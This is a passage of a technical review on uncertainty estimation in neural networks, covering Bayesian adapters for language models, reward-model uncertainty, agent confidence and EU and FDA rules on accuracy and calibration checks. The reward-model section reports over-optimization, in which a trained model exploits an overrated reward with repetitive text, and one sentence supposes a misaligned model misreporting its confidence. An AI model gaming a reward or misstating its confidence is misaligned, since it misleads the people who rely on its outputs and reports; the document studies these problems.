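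Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether the entropy-based split uses appropriate measures: conditional entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information for epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose a learner knows nothing about the chance of disease and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits. A second learner has ruled out everything except 0% and 100%, which it considers equally likely. Its mutual information is higher, at 1 bit, even though it knows more.

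Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information because it measures how much we expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right. By that standard, the second learner should score higher, since knowing the right model would settle the diagnosis. No experiment can resolve this disagreement, because it is about what epistemic uncertainty means.

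These measures reward different things, which is one reason the rankings of methods vary so much:

| Measure | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Probabilities that match outcomes on average | Whether risky cases stand out from safe ones |
| NLL | High probability for the correct answer | Whether a gain comes from accuracy or from better error bars |
| AUROC for mistakes | More uncertainty on wrong answers than on right ones | Error bars of the wrong size |
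| AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | More uncertainty on one chosen set of inputs | Other kinds of unfamiliar input |
| Accuracy after abstaining | Few errors among the remaining predictions | Weak uncertainty estimates in a very accurate network |
| Variance of the top probability | Disagreement between models | Cases that all the models find ambiguous |
| Coverage | Ranges that contain the truth at the stated rate | Ranges that are needlessly wide |

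### Comparing estimates with a known answer

A more direct test needs data for which researchers know the correct uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, created such data by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outputs from a known prior with known noise, which let them calculate the correct posterior. Mucsányi co-wrote the paper, so it is a follow-up to the 2024 benchmark rather than an outside replication.

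Their main measure of epistemic uncertainty is the extra error we should expect from a network because we don't know the true function. With squared error, it has two parts:

$$\text{EU}(x) = \text{Var}[f(x)] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \hat{f}(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ ranges over the functions that remain plausible given the data, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the network's prediction. Suppose the plausible functions have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 at some input, but the network predicts 8. The epistemic uncertainty is $1 + (8 - 5)^2 = 10$. A linearized model centers its error bars on the network's prediction, so its estimate would be 1 even if it had the right variance.

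All 17 methods in the test tracked the variance more closely than the full quantity. Rank correlations with the full quantity ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods were based on Gaussian processes.

The results on separating the two kinds of uncertainty were more encouraging than those from 2024. Aleatoric uncertainty and the posterior variance were themselves correlated in these data, at 0.42 on average. The Laplace method's two estimates had a correlation of 0.40, so by this standard they were not too highly correlated. Measured against the full quantity, their correlation was still 0.20 too high. These tests used small regression networks, so they don't overturn the ImageNet result.

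Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty could identify red ones. The Laplace method ranked tenth of 17, with an AUROC of 0.933. But the test was easy, since distance from the training data alone gave 0.982. When they compared only red and white wines at the same distance from the training data, the ensemble did best, with 0.666, and the Laplace method came last, with 0.424. An AUROC below 0.5 means the method tended to be more certain about the red wines than the white ones.

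Estimates are probably poor partly because a network can give very different inputs similar features. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, helped preserve the distances between inputs in these tests. It raised the Laplace method's correlation with the correct epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1. But the limit applies during training, so an engineer can't simply add it to a downloaded network.

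### Would the exact posterior recognize unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers often test approximations to the posterior by how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. This assumes that the exact posterior would detect them well. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) warns that such tests create a "false impression" that the exact posterior would do so.

Even an exact Bayesian posterior can be certain about inputs far from the data. Suppose a learner considers only straight lines and sees two points without noise. Only one line fits, so the posterior has no uncertainty anywhere. Bayesian inference measures uncertainty about which candidate function is right, so unfamiliar inputs get wide error bars only if the remaining candidates make different predictions for them.

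Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, tested this with infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference because they are equivalent to Gaussian processes. With common network designs, the resulting uncertainty didn't reflect where the data came from and was unsuitable for out-of-distribution detection. Networks of ordinary size behaved similarly under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

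Other experiments are more favorable. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. This method was better than deep ensembles at detecting house numbers and CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, but consistently less robust to corrupted test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian scores beat comparable non-Bayesian ones with at most 5,000 training images. Bayesian scores can therefore be useful, especially when data are scarce, but a better approximation to the posterior won't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better.

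### Disagreement that shrinks in larger models

Kirsch found that epistemic uncertainty can appear to vanish as models grow. The effect is easiest to see in an ensemble whose members are also ensembles. If single networks' predictions have a variance of 0.09, the averages of nine independent networks have a variance of 0.01. The larger the inner ensembles, the more closely their averages agree, even without any new data.

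Kirsch demonstrated this by sorting 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups got larger, the mutual information on pictures of house numbers fell sharply, and detection of those pictures gradually worsened. The mutual information also fell in single networks when Kirsch made simple digit classifiers wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

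Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. Splitting large image models into smaller sub-models recovered some of the lost uncertainty, which supports this hypothesis, but Kirsch acknowledges there may be other explanations.

The wider digit classifiers became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so their uncertainty estimates still ranked images usefully even though the estimates were smaller. An engineer who kept the same referral threshold after moving to a larger model could still miss cases that the smaller model would have referred. Kirsch's experiments compared separately trained networks, while linearized error bars come from the derivatives of a single network, so it is unclear whether they shrink in the same way.

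### Calibration when the data change

Concern about calibration under distribution shift grew after a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, the study found that networks calibrated on familiar data could be confidently wrong after a shift, and that ensembles generally handled the shift better than Monte Carlo dropout.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the methods were more robust on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Under the most severe corruptions of ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25%, but the scores from nearly all the methods still separated correct from incorrect predictions almost as well as on uncorrupted images. Calibration also held up, at least under mild corruption. On CIFAR-10, the scores worsened along with accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's much wider variety of training photographs may explain the difference.

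Two newer studies are less reassuring. One of them, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), tested methods on seven datasets with increasingly strong shifts. Without a shift, all four conformal methods came close to their target coverage, and the Bayesian networks and ensembles came nearly as close. Coverage fell under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one. Only methods that could abstain had any chance of maintaining their target coverage on the cases where they made a prediction.

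*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models trained on images of the Earth's surface. On images covered by thick clouds, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian process on top of the model's features, which resembles last-layer linearization, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. The Gaussian process result is encouraging for last-layer methods, although none of the three approaches fully restored calibration.

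### The case for sampling

*Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that researchers should stop refining Gaussian approximations and sample from the posterior instead. A Gaussian around one set of trained weights has a fixed shape and covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. Markov chains can follow the posterior's actual shape, and chains started from separately trained networks can explore different peaks.

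They also argue that the main objection to sampling, that it takes too long, is out of date. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training. With recent methods, it takes about as long as training once each chain has a good starting point. In a small regression test, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer to run. The Laplace approximation also did worse than sampling in this test.

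Sampling also did well on larger networks. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10, sampling had an NLL of 0.26 and 91% accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 90% for an ensemble. The same study found that sampling also outperformed the Laplace approximation. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, sampling had an NLL of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for an ensemble, and both had 77% accuracy. These examples show that sampling can outperform other methods, but not how often, because Sommer and Rügamer selected them from the literature, including their own work.

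Critics object that nobody can confirm a sampling chain has reached the true posterior of a large network. Sommer and Rügamer agree, but defend sampling as a better approximation rather than an exact method.

Prediction still requires a lot of computation, because each sample is a complete set of weights and the network has to process the input once with each set. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a plain network or a fully linearized method, even when ten processor cores share the work. They propose compressing thousands of samples into a small set that gives nearly the same predictions, but they describe this as an open problem.

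## Does the approach work for large language models?

Linearized Bayesian models can make a fine-tuned language model much better calibrated, but they usually treat only a small set of added weights as uncertain. In recent tests, temperature scaling often did about as well.

Model size is one obstacle. GPT-2, the language model in the last-layer comparison, has 124 million weights, while Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion. A full covariance matrix over Llama-2-7B's weights would take up roughly 200 exabytes.

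Language also allows many wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris" and 25% to "The capital is Paris". Its probability is split among three wordings, but all of it goes to the same city. Each answer is also a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely.

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text. Linearization needs the network's derivatives, so outside users can't apply it to these models.

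### Error bars for an adapter

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost by freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0\,a + B A\,a$$

Here $a$ is the signal entering the layer and $h$ is the output. In Llama-2-7B, a typical $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so the two added matrices, together called an adapter, have only 65,536 weights. In a usual setup, the adapters for the whole model have about 6 million weights.

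Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which computes error bars from these weights alone. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way.
2. Fit a Gaussian around the trained adapter weights. Their full covariance would still take up 144 terabytes, so the method uses KFAC and treats $A$ and $B$ as separate layers. For each of them, one KFAC matrix has only 8 rows, but the other has 4,096 and would be as large as $W_0$. The method keeps a low-rank version of the larger one.
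3. Choose the prior precision by marginal likelihood or on held-out data.
4. Linearize the model in the adapter weights. For a new question, this gives a Gaussian over the scores of the possible answers.
5. Draw scores from the Gaussian, apply softmax to each draw and average the probabilities.

Yang and colleagues tested the approach on six sets of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question with a single token, such as "A" or "B", which avoids the difficulties with wording and sequences.

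In the WinoGrande-S dataset, the model chooses between two options. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was right 67% of the time, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 3.15, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each option a probability of 50%. Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL to 0.60 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.312 to 0.021, with almost the same accuracy. An ensemble of three adapters had an ECE of 0.247.

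The earlier layers seem to matter less when the prior and stopping point are chosen using held-out data. Treating only the output layer's adapter as uncertain gave an ECE of 0.228, but this fell to 0.116 when Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training questions, used them to tune the prior and chose the stopping point by accuracy on them. Treating all the adapters as uncertain gave 0.078 in this setup, so the gap was much smaller, and the output layer alone had the lower ECE on three of the six tasks.

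Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions, and tested it on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE on health questions from 0.342 to 0.179. This is a large improvement, but probabilities that are off by 18 percentage points on average are too inaccurate for a 5% referral threshold.

### Where the 84% comes from

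*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the ECE by up to 84%. The method makes $A$ and $B$ random, controls them through smaller random matrices, and learns the distribution during fine-tuning, rather than using a Laplace approximation.

The 84% is the reduction on WinoGrande-S with Llama-2-7B, compared with ordinary LoRA. Laplace-LoRA's reduction on the same task was 75%. The table gives the ECE for all six tasks, with the temperature and Laplace-LoRA's prior tuned on held-out questions:

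| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| WinoGrande-M | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of the six tasks. On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA had a low ECE, but its NLL was 0.79, higher than the 0.66 for Laplace-LoRA and the 0.69 for always answering 50%. A few very confident mistakes could explain this.

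Some of the gain over ordinary LoRA may also come from label smoothing, a training technique that discourages extreme probabilities. Lin and colleagues used it for their method, but their ECE figures for ordinary LoRA are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2023.

Bayesian-LoRA's lead was more consistent when larger models were tested on mathematics problems. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, the ECE was 0.122 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.071 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.058 with Bayesian-LoRA. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 0.090, 0.071 and 0.063.

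### A benchmark with harder tasks

The six tasks in the table have become poor tests of fine-tuning, because newer models can answer many of the questions without it. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On such a task, a Bayesian adapter mostly recalibrates answers the model could already give.

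Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark adds tasks on which fine-tuning substantially improves accuracy. For example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2% on working out the output of a logic circuit drawn in text characters. They compared nine methods, using Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and related models that also accept images.

On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with two of the newest Bayesian methods at every model size. On WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the results of all nine methods became more similar as it grew. We would expect this if the error bars measure uncertainty about the fine-tuning, because more data reduces that uncertainty.

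Laplace-LoRA's results varied between datasets, and it needed far more memory for predictions than any other method, especially with larger models. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1% to 5% extra memory, but they measured this during fine-tuning and while fitting the Gaussian. Predictions also require derivatives for each new question, which probably explains the difference. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Laplace-LoRA took more than four times as long as ordinary LoRA to make predictions.

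Laplace-LoRA also did poorly at active learning. The models had to match a plotted curve to its equation, starting with ten labeled examples and choosing ten more each round. Every other Bayesian method had a better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA's curvature estimate is poor with so few examples.

The results were better for medical images with heavy added noise. Ordinary adapters remained confident about the images they got wrong, while Laplace-LoRA and several other Bayesian methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling was competitive here too.

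Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is probably the simpler choice for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. Among the Bayesian methods, they consider BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) the most promising. Samplawski also led the development of ScalaBL, so the ranking isn't fully independent. BLoB and ScalaBL learn the spread of the weights during fine-tuning.

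*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TFB, which starts from a finished adapter, as Laplace-LoRA does. TFB adds random noise to the adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps the change in the loss within a small tolerance. Wilson and colleagues use a similar rule of thumb to set the noise for NUQLS in classification.

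These three methods draw random weights and run the original network with them, without linearizing it. They avoid the mismatch that Immer and colleagues found because they also use the original network to choose the spread of the weights, based on how well it performs with the random weights.

### Doubt about the fine-tuning only

Laplace-LoRA treats the pretrained weights as certain. Its error bars show how much an answer could change under other plausible adapters, but not how much it could change if pretraining had gone differently. Suppose a model learned an outdated drug dose during pretraining. If all plausible adapters leave that answer unchanged, the error bars will be narrow even though the answer is wrong. A wider prior on the adapters would make the error bars larger overall, but it wouldn't identify the answers that rest on faulty pretraining.

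It still makes sense to start with the adapters because, as Yang and colleagues point out, large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, and fine-tuning them on small datasets often makes them overconfident.

The pretrained knowledge still has to be relevant to the task. In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) used language models to choose which molecules to test next, in some cases with a Laplace approximation over adapters. The models were useful only if they had been pretrained or fine-tuned on chemistry data.

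### Discounting uncertain rewards

Researchers have also applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models, which developers use to align language models with human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler alternative is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

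Both approaches search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called over-optimization. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that had trained on such scores for too long. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, it kept repeating phrases like "ensure compliance" and "ensure quality". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model used as a substitute for human judgment scored it −0.9.

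Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score:

$$\tilde r = r - k\sqrt{v}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $v$ is the variance that Laplace-LoRA estimates for that score, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one answer scores 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 4 with a standard deviation of 2. With $k=1$, the adjusted scores are 2.5 and 2, so the first answer ranks higher.

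Yang and colleagues tested this with a reward model of 70 million weights, trained on the larger model's judgments. A language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With ordinary scores, the larger model's rating of the chosen answers began to fall once $n$ was large enough. The penalty reduced this decline. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and an ensemble with the penalty did better still.

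The results appear as curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to judge. The conclusion says the method also worked in RLHF, but the results section covers only best-of-$n$ sampling. The reward model was also tiny. A larger model supplied both the training labels and the final ratings, so the test doesn't show how well the penalty would work with inconsistent human judgments.

Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself imply a penalty for uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that uncertainty raises the effective reward under one common formulation, which treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Averaging an exponential gives extra weight to high values of $r$, so for a Gaussian reward the effective score is $r + v/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=1$,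 the two answers above would score about 3.1 and 6, and the uncertain one would win. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a deliberate choice to be cautious, which makes sense when the search tends to find overrated answers.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including a Laplace approximation over the final layer, on models with up to 32 billion weights. The Laplace version did best in most settings on a score that rewards confident correct preferences and penalizes confident wrong ones. But an ensemble of small networks did better after training on one of the three datasets.

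The choice of starting model mattered more. The last-layer version did well when the underlying model had already been fine-tuned to predict preferences, but otherwise did worse than methods that adapt the earlier layers. This comparison leaves out Laplace-LoRA and doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates reduce over-optimization.

### Confidence without access to the weights

Users who can't access a model's weights can prompt it to state a confidence level, which researchers call verbalized or stated confidence. They can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "Paris", the agreement is 70%. Answers can be grouped by meaning so that different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", count as the same answer.

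Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are often effective, and they also work for free-form text. But every answer comes from the same weights, so a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it ten times out of ten and state high confidence in it. A misaligned model might also misreport its confidence. Shi and colleagues argue that such methods can't capture uncertainty about the model because they don't represent a distribution over its weights. Adapter methods do represent one, but only over the adapter's weights, so they may miss the same false fact.

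### Agents that take many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. Two agents answered questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps. Two others did simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence:

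| Agent and task | Success rate | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 reports. Averaging over all steps can hide this pattern, because early underconfidence partly cancels late overconfidence.

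Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. On the household tasks, the baseline was better calibrated and better at separating successful runs from failures. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a high step number suggests failure. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it was usually more confident in failed runs than in successful ones. On the question task, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the baseline but was much worse calibrated, and the results for Qwen were inconclusive.

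Confidence in single actions wasn't a reliable warning of mistakes either. In household runs where Qwen made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through on average, and its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. Only 10% of these runs succeeded.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to calculate the chance that a whole run will succeed, because errors in different steps may be related. If two steps each have a 90% chance of being right, both are right 81% of the time when the errors are independent, but 90% of the time when they always occur together. For Qwen's household runs, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but the agent got through all 20 without a mistake in 62% of runs.

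Lin and colleagues didn't test Laplace-LoRA or other weight-based methods in these experiments. Such methods might give better warnings, but their error bars wouldn't cover failures caused by an agent's tools or surroundings, such as a search engine returning an outdated page.

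## Do laws and standards require uncertainty estimates, and how can they be checked?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report how accurate their systems are and to tell users about known limits. The articles that set out these duties don't require an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Wilson and colleagues go further, claiming that safe adoption requires estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

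A hospital might learn from a manual that a network detects 94% of diseased scans and has not been tested on another manufacturer's machine. A doctor cannot tell from these facts whether the network's prediction for a particular scan is uncertain.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must declare the level of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use.

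*Article 13* requires instructions that tell users about the system's limits. These must cover "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy, which would include a change of scanner if the developer knows that it causes errors. Where applicable, the instructions must also help users interpret the output.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring uncertainty estimates for individual predictions. The people who oversee a system must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and override that output in any particular situation. An uncertainty score for each case could help with all three, but a developer might also try to comply in other ways, such as better training for users or tools that explain the output.

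None of the three articles mentions calibration or epistemic uncertainty, or recommends a particular method for estimating uncertainty. A lawyer could argue that calibration error is a "relevant accuracy metric" for a system that reports probabilities, but this is unclear from the text. Under Article 15, robustness measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Deferral to a doctor could be such a plan, but it is optional.

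These articles are binding law, but they don't apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending regulation from July 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to standalone high-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

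The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how developers can comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Those standards could include calibration metrics, even though the Act's articles don't mention them.

The amendment treats some industries separately. When the Commission writes rules on AI safety components in aviation, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 to 15. For machinery, it must add AI safety requirements that reflect those of the Act and apply by August 2, 2028.

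Engineers also use documents that aren't binding by themselves, though a contract or a regulator can require compliance with them. These include the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning, the specification ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### What the FDA recommends for medical devices

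The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Its recommendations are nonbinding, but some of the rules behind them are binding, including the rule that a device's labeling must give adequate directions for safe use. In October 2026, the agency listed finalizing the guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

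For accuracy, the FDA suggests metrics such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the device detects, and the AUROC, which doesn't test calibration. The FDA adds that "all performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals". If a device detects the disease in 180 of 200 diseased patients, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 94%. Such intervals express uncertainty about the device's average performance, not about a particular patient, so they can't help a doctor decide which cases to check.

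The recommendations on limits are more detailed. Labeling should describe all known limitations and report performance across important subgroups, generally including patient characteristics, sites and "data collection equipment". This could reveal a problem with a particular scanner if the manufacturer tested it. The FDA gives the example of training data that include only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the device suggests that form as a diagnosis. Such a warning describes epistemic uncertainty without using the term, but it can cover only gaps that the manufacturer knows about.

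If a device displays an uncertainty score, its labeling should explain the score, because the guidance covers any extra metrics that "add context to the model output". Under the guidance, manufacturers should also describe "calibration" procedures, but here this means setting up and maintaining the device, not checking whether its probabilities match outcomes.

### How many misses are too many?

A hospital can test a developer's claim that a network's error bars are calibrated. According to Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, testing is the only way to support such a claim for learned systems, because they lack the first-principles calibration guarantees that some classical tracking methods have. This also applies to linearized models. Valentin's tests give a pass or a fail, whereas with a score such as the expected calibration error, someone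 must still decide what value is good enough.

Suppose a network measures the thickness of the retina and gives a range for each patient that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Among 200 patients, we would expect ten ranges to miss. If the patients are independent and each range has a 5% chance of missing, the probability of at least $m$ misses is

$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{k=m}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{200-k}$$

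A perfectly calibrated network would have 15 or more misses 7.8% of the time and 16 or more 4.4% of the time. At the 5% level, the hospital should therefore reject the claim if it finds 16 or more misses.

The test is one-sided, so it never rejects a network for having too few misses. Valentin recommends this for safety because overly narrow ranges hide risk, while overly wide ones mainly make a system overcautious. But a network could pass by always giving an absurdly wide range, so the hospital also needs a limit on the width of the ranges or on the number of cases the system refers.

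Passing the test is only modest evidence of calibration:

| True coverage | Expected misses in 200 | Chance that the test rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 4% |
| 93% | 14 | 33% |
| 92% | 16 | 54% |
| 90% | 20 | 86% |
| 85% | 30 | over 99% |

A network with twice the claimed number of misses still passes about one time in seven.

The sample is even less useful for detecting rare, serious failures. If the network gets one patient in 1,000 grossly wrong, there is an 82% chance that the 200 patients include no such case. A failure would have to affect about 1.5% of patients, or one in 67, for the sample to have a 95% chance of including even one case. The test also doesn't measure how far the true value lies outside the range, so a disastrous error counts the same as a near miss.

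### Tolerance margins and repeated tests

With very large samples, the test can reject a network for trivial errors. Given a million predictions, it would almost certainly reject a network whose 95% ranges contain the true value 94.9% of the time. Valentin therefore adds a tolerance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the test rejects only if the data are hard to reconcile with a coverage of 93%.

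For 200 patients, this raises the threshold from 16 misses to 21 and lowers the chance of catching a network with 90% coverage from 86% to 44%. A hospital that wants a tolerance therefore also needs a larger sample. Valentin also gives a simpler rule, which accepts a network if its observed coverage is at least 93%. Because this rule makes no allowance for chance, with 200 patients it would reject a network with exactly 93% coverage 43% of the time.

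A developer may claim that the 50%, 80% and 95% ranges are all calibrated, but testing more ranges increases the risk of a false rejection. Ten independent tests at the 5% significance level would reject a perfectly calibrated network about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps this risk to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each uses a 0.5% significance level, and the threshold for rejecting the 95% ranges rises from 16 misses to 20.

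This correction is stricter than necessary because the tests use the same patients. Valentin prefers a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks all levels together. Its one-sided version rejects the claim if observed coverage at any level falls below the stated coverage by more than

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions and $\alpha$ is the allowed rate of false rejection. For 200 patients and a 5% rate, $c$ is 8.7 percentage points. The test is good at detecting ranges that are too narrow at the middle levels, but the same margin is very generous at the high levels that matter most for safety. The 95% ranges could miss 27 times in 200 without triggering a rejection. A hospital that relies on the 95% ranges should test them directly.

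Valentin applied both approaches to a year of next-day temperature forecasts. Separate tests at 18 levels rejected the forecaster because its coverage was too low at several high levels, though it passed when they allowed a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The forecaster passed the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with no tolerance. With 365 forecasts, however, that test has a margin of 6.4 percentage points, so it could also pass a forecaster whose 95% ranges contain the actual temperature only 89% of the time.

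A two-sided version of the test rejected the forecaster because its forecasts were slightly biased. Valentin describes the one-sided test as effectively insensitive to bias and considers this appropriate when only the width of the ranges matters, but the test is insensitive only to small biases. If the errors follow a bell curve, a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation lowers the coverage of a 95% range to about 94%, while a bias of one standard deviation lowers it to 83%.

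A network that is calibrated only on average can pass any of these tests. Valentin's partial remedy is to group the predictions by their stated uncertainty and test each group, since a network that is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is low is especially dangerous. This requires much more data. With five groups of 40 patients and a Bonferroni correction, a calibrated network should have about two misses per group, but a group fails only at seven, so it could pass even if 15% of its ranges miss the true value.

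### Checking a system while it is in use

The hospital has to choose the sample size for these tests in advance. If it repeated the test after every patient and stopped at the first rejection, it would reject a calibrated network far more than 5% of the time.

For continuous checks, Valentin uses e-values, which work like a running bet against the developer's claim. The hospital first chooses an alternative to the claimed coverage of 95%, such as 90%. The e-value starts at 1. After each patient, the hospital multiplies it by how much more likely the result is under the alternative than under the claim. A miss multiplies it by $0.10/0.05 = 2$, and a hit multiplies it by $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.947$. If the claim is true, the average factor is

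$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.90}{0.95} = 1$$

so the bet has no expected gain. The monitor raises an alarm when the e-value exceeds 20. For a calibrated network, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, no matter how often the hospital looks.

Continuous checking makes the test less sensitive. With 16 misses in 200 patients, the e-value is only about 3, although the fixed test would reject the claim. The e-value exceeds 20 after 200 patients only if there are at least 19 misses, though a cluster of misses could set off the alarm earlier.

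If the true coverage is 94%, an e-value based on the 90% alternative tends to shrink, so the monitor will probably never detect the shortfall. An alternative closer to the claimed coverage could detect it, but would respond more slowly to large failures.

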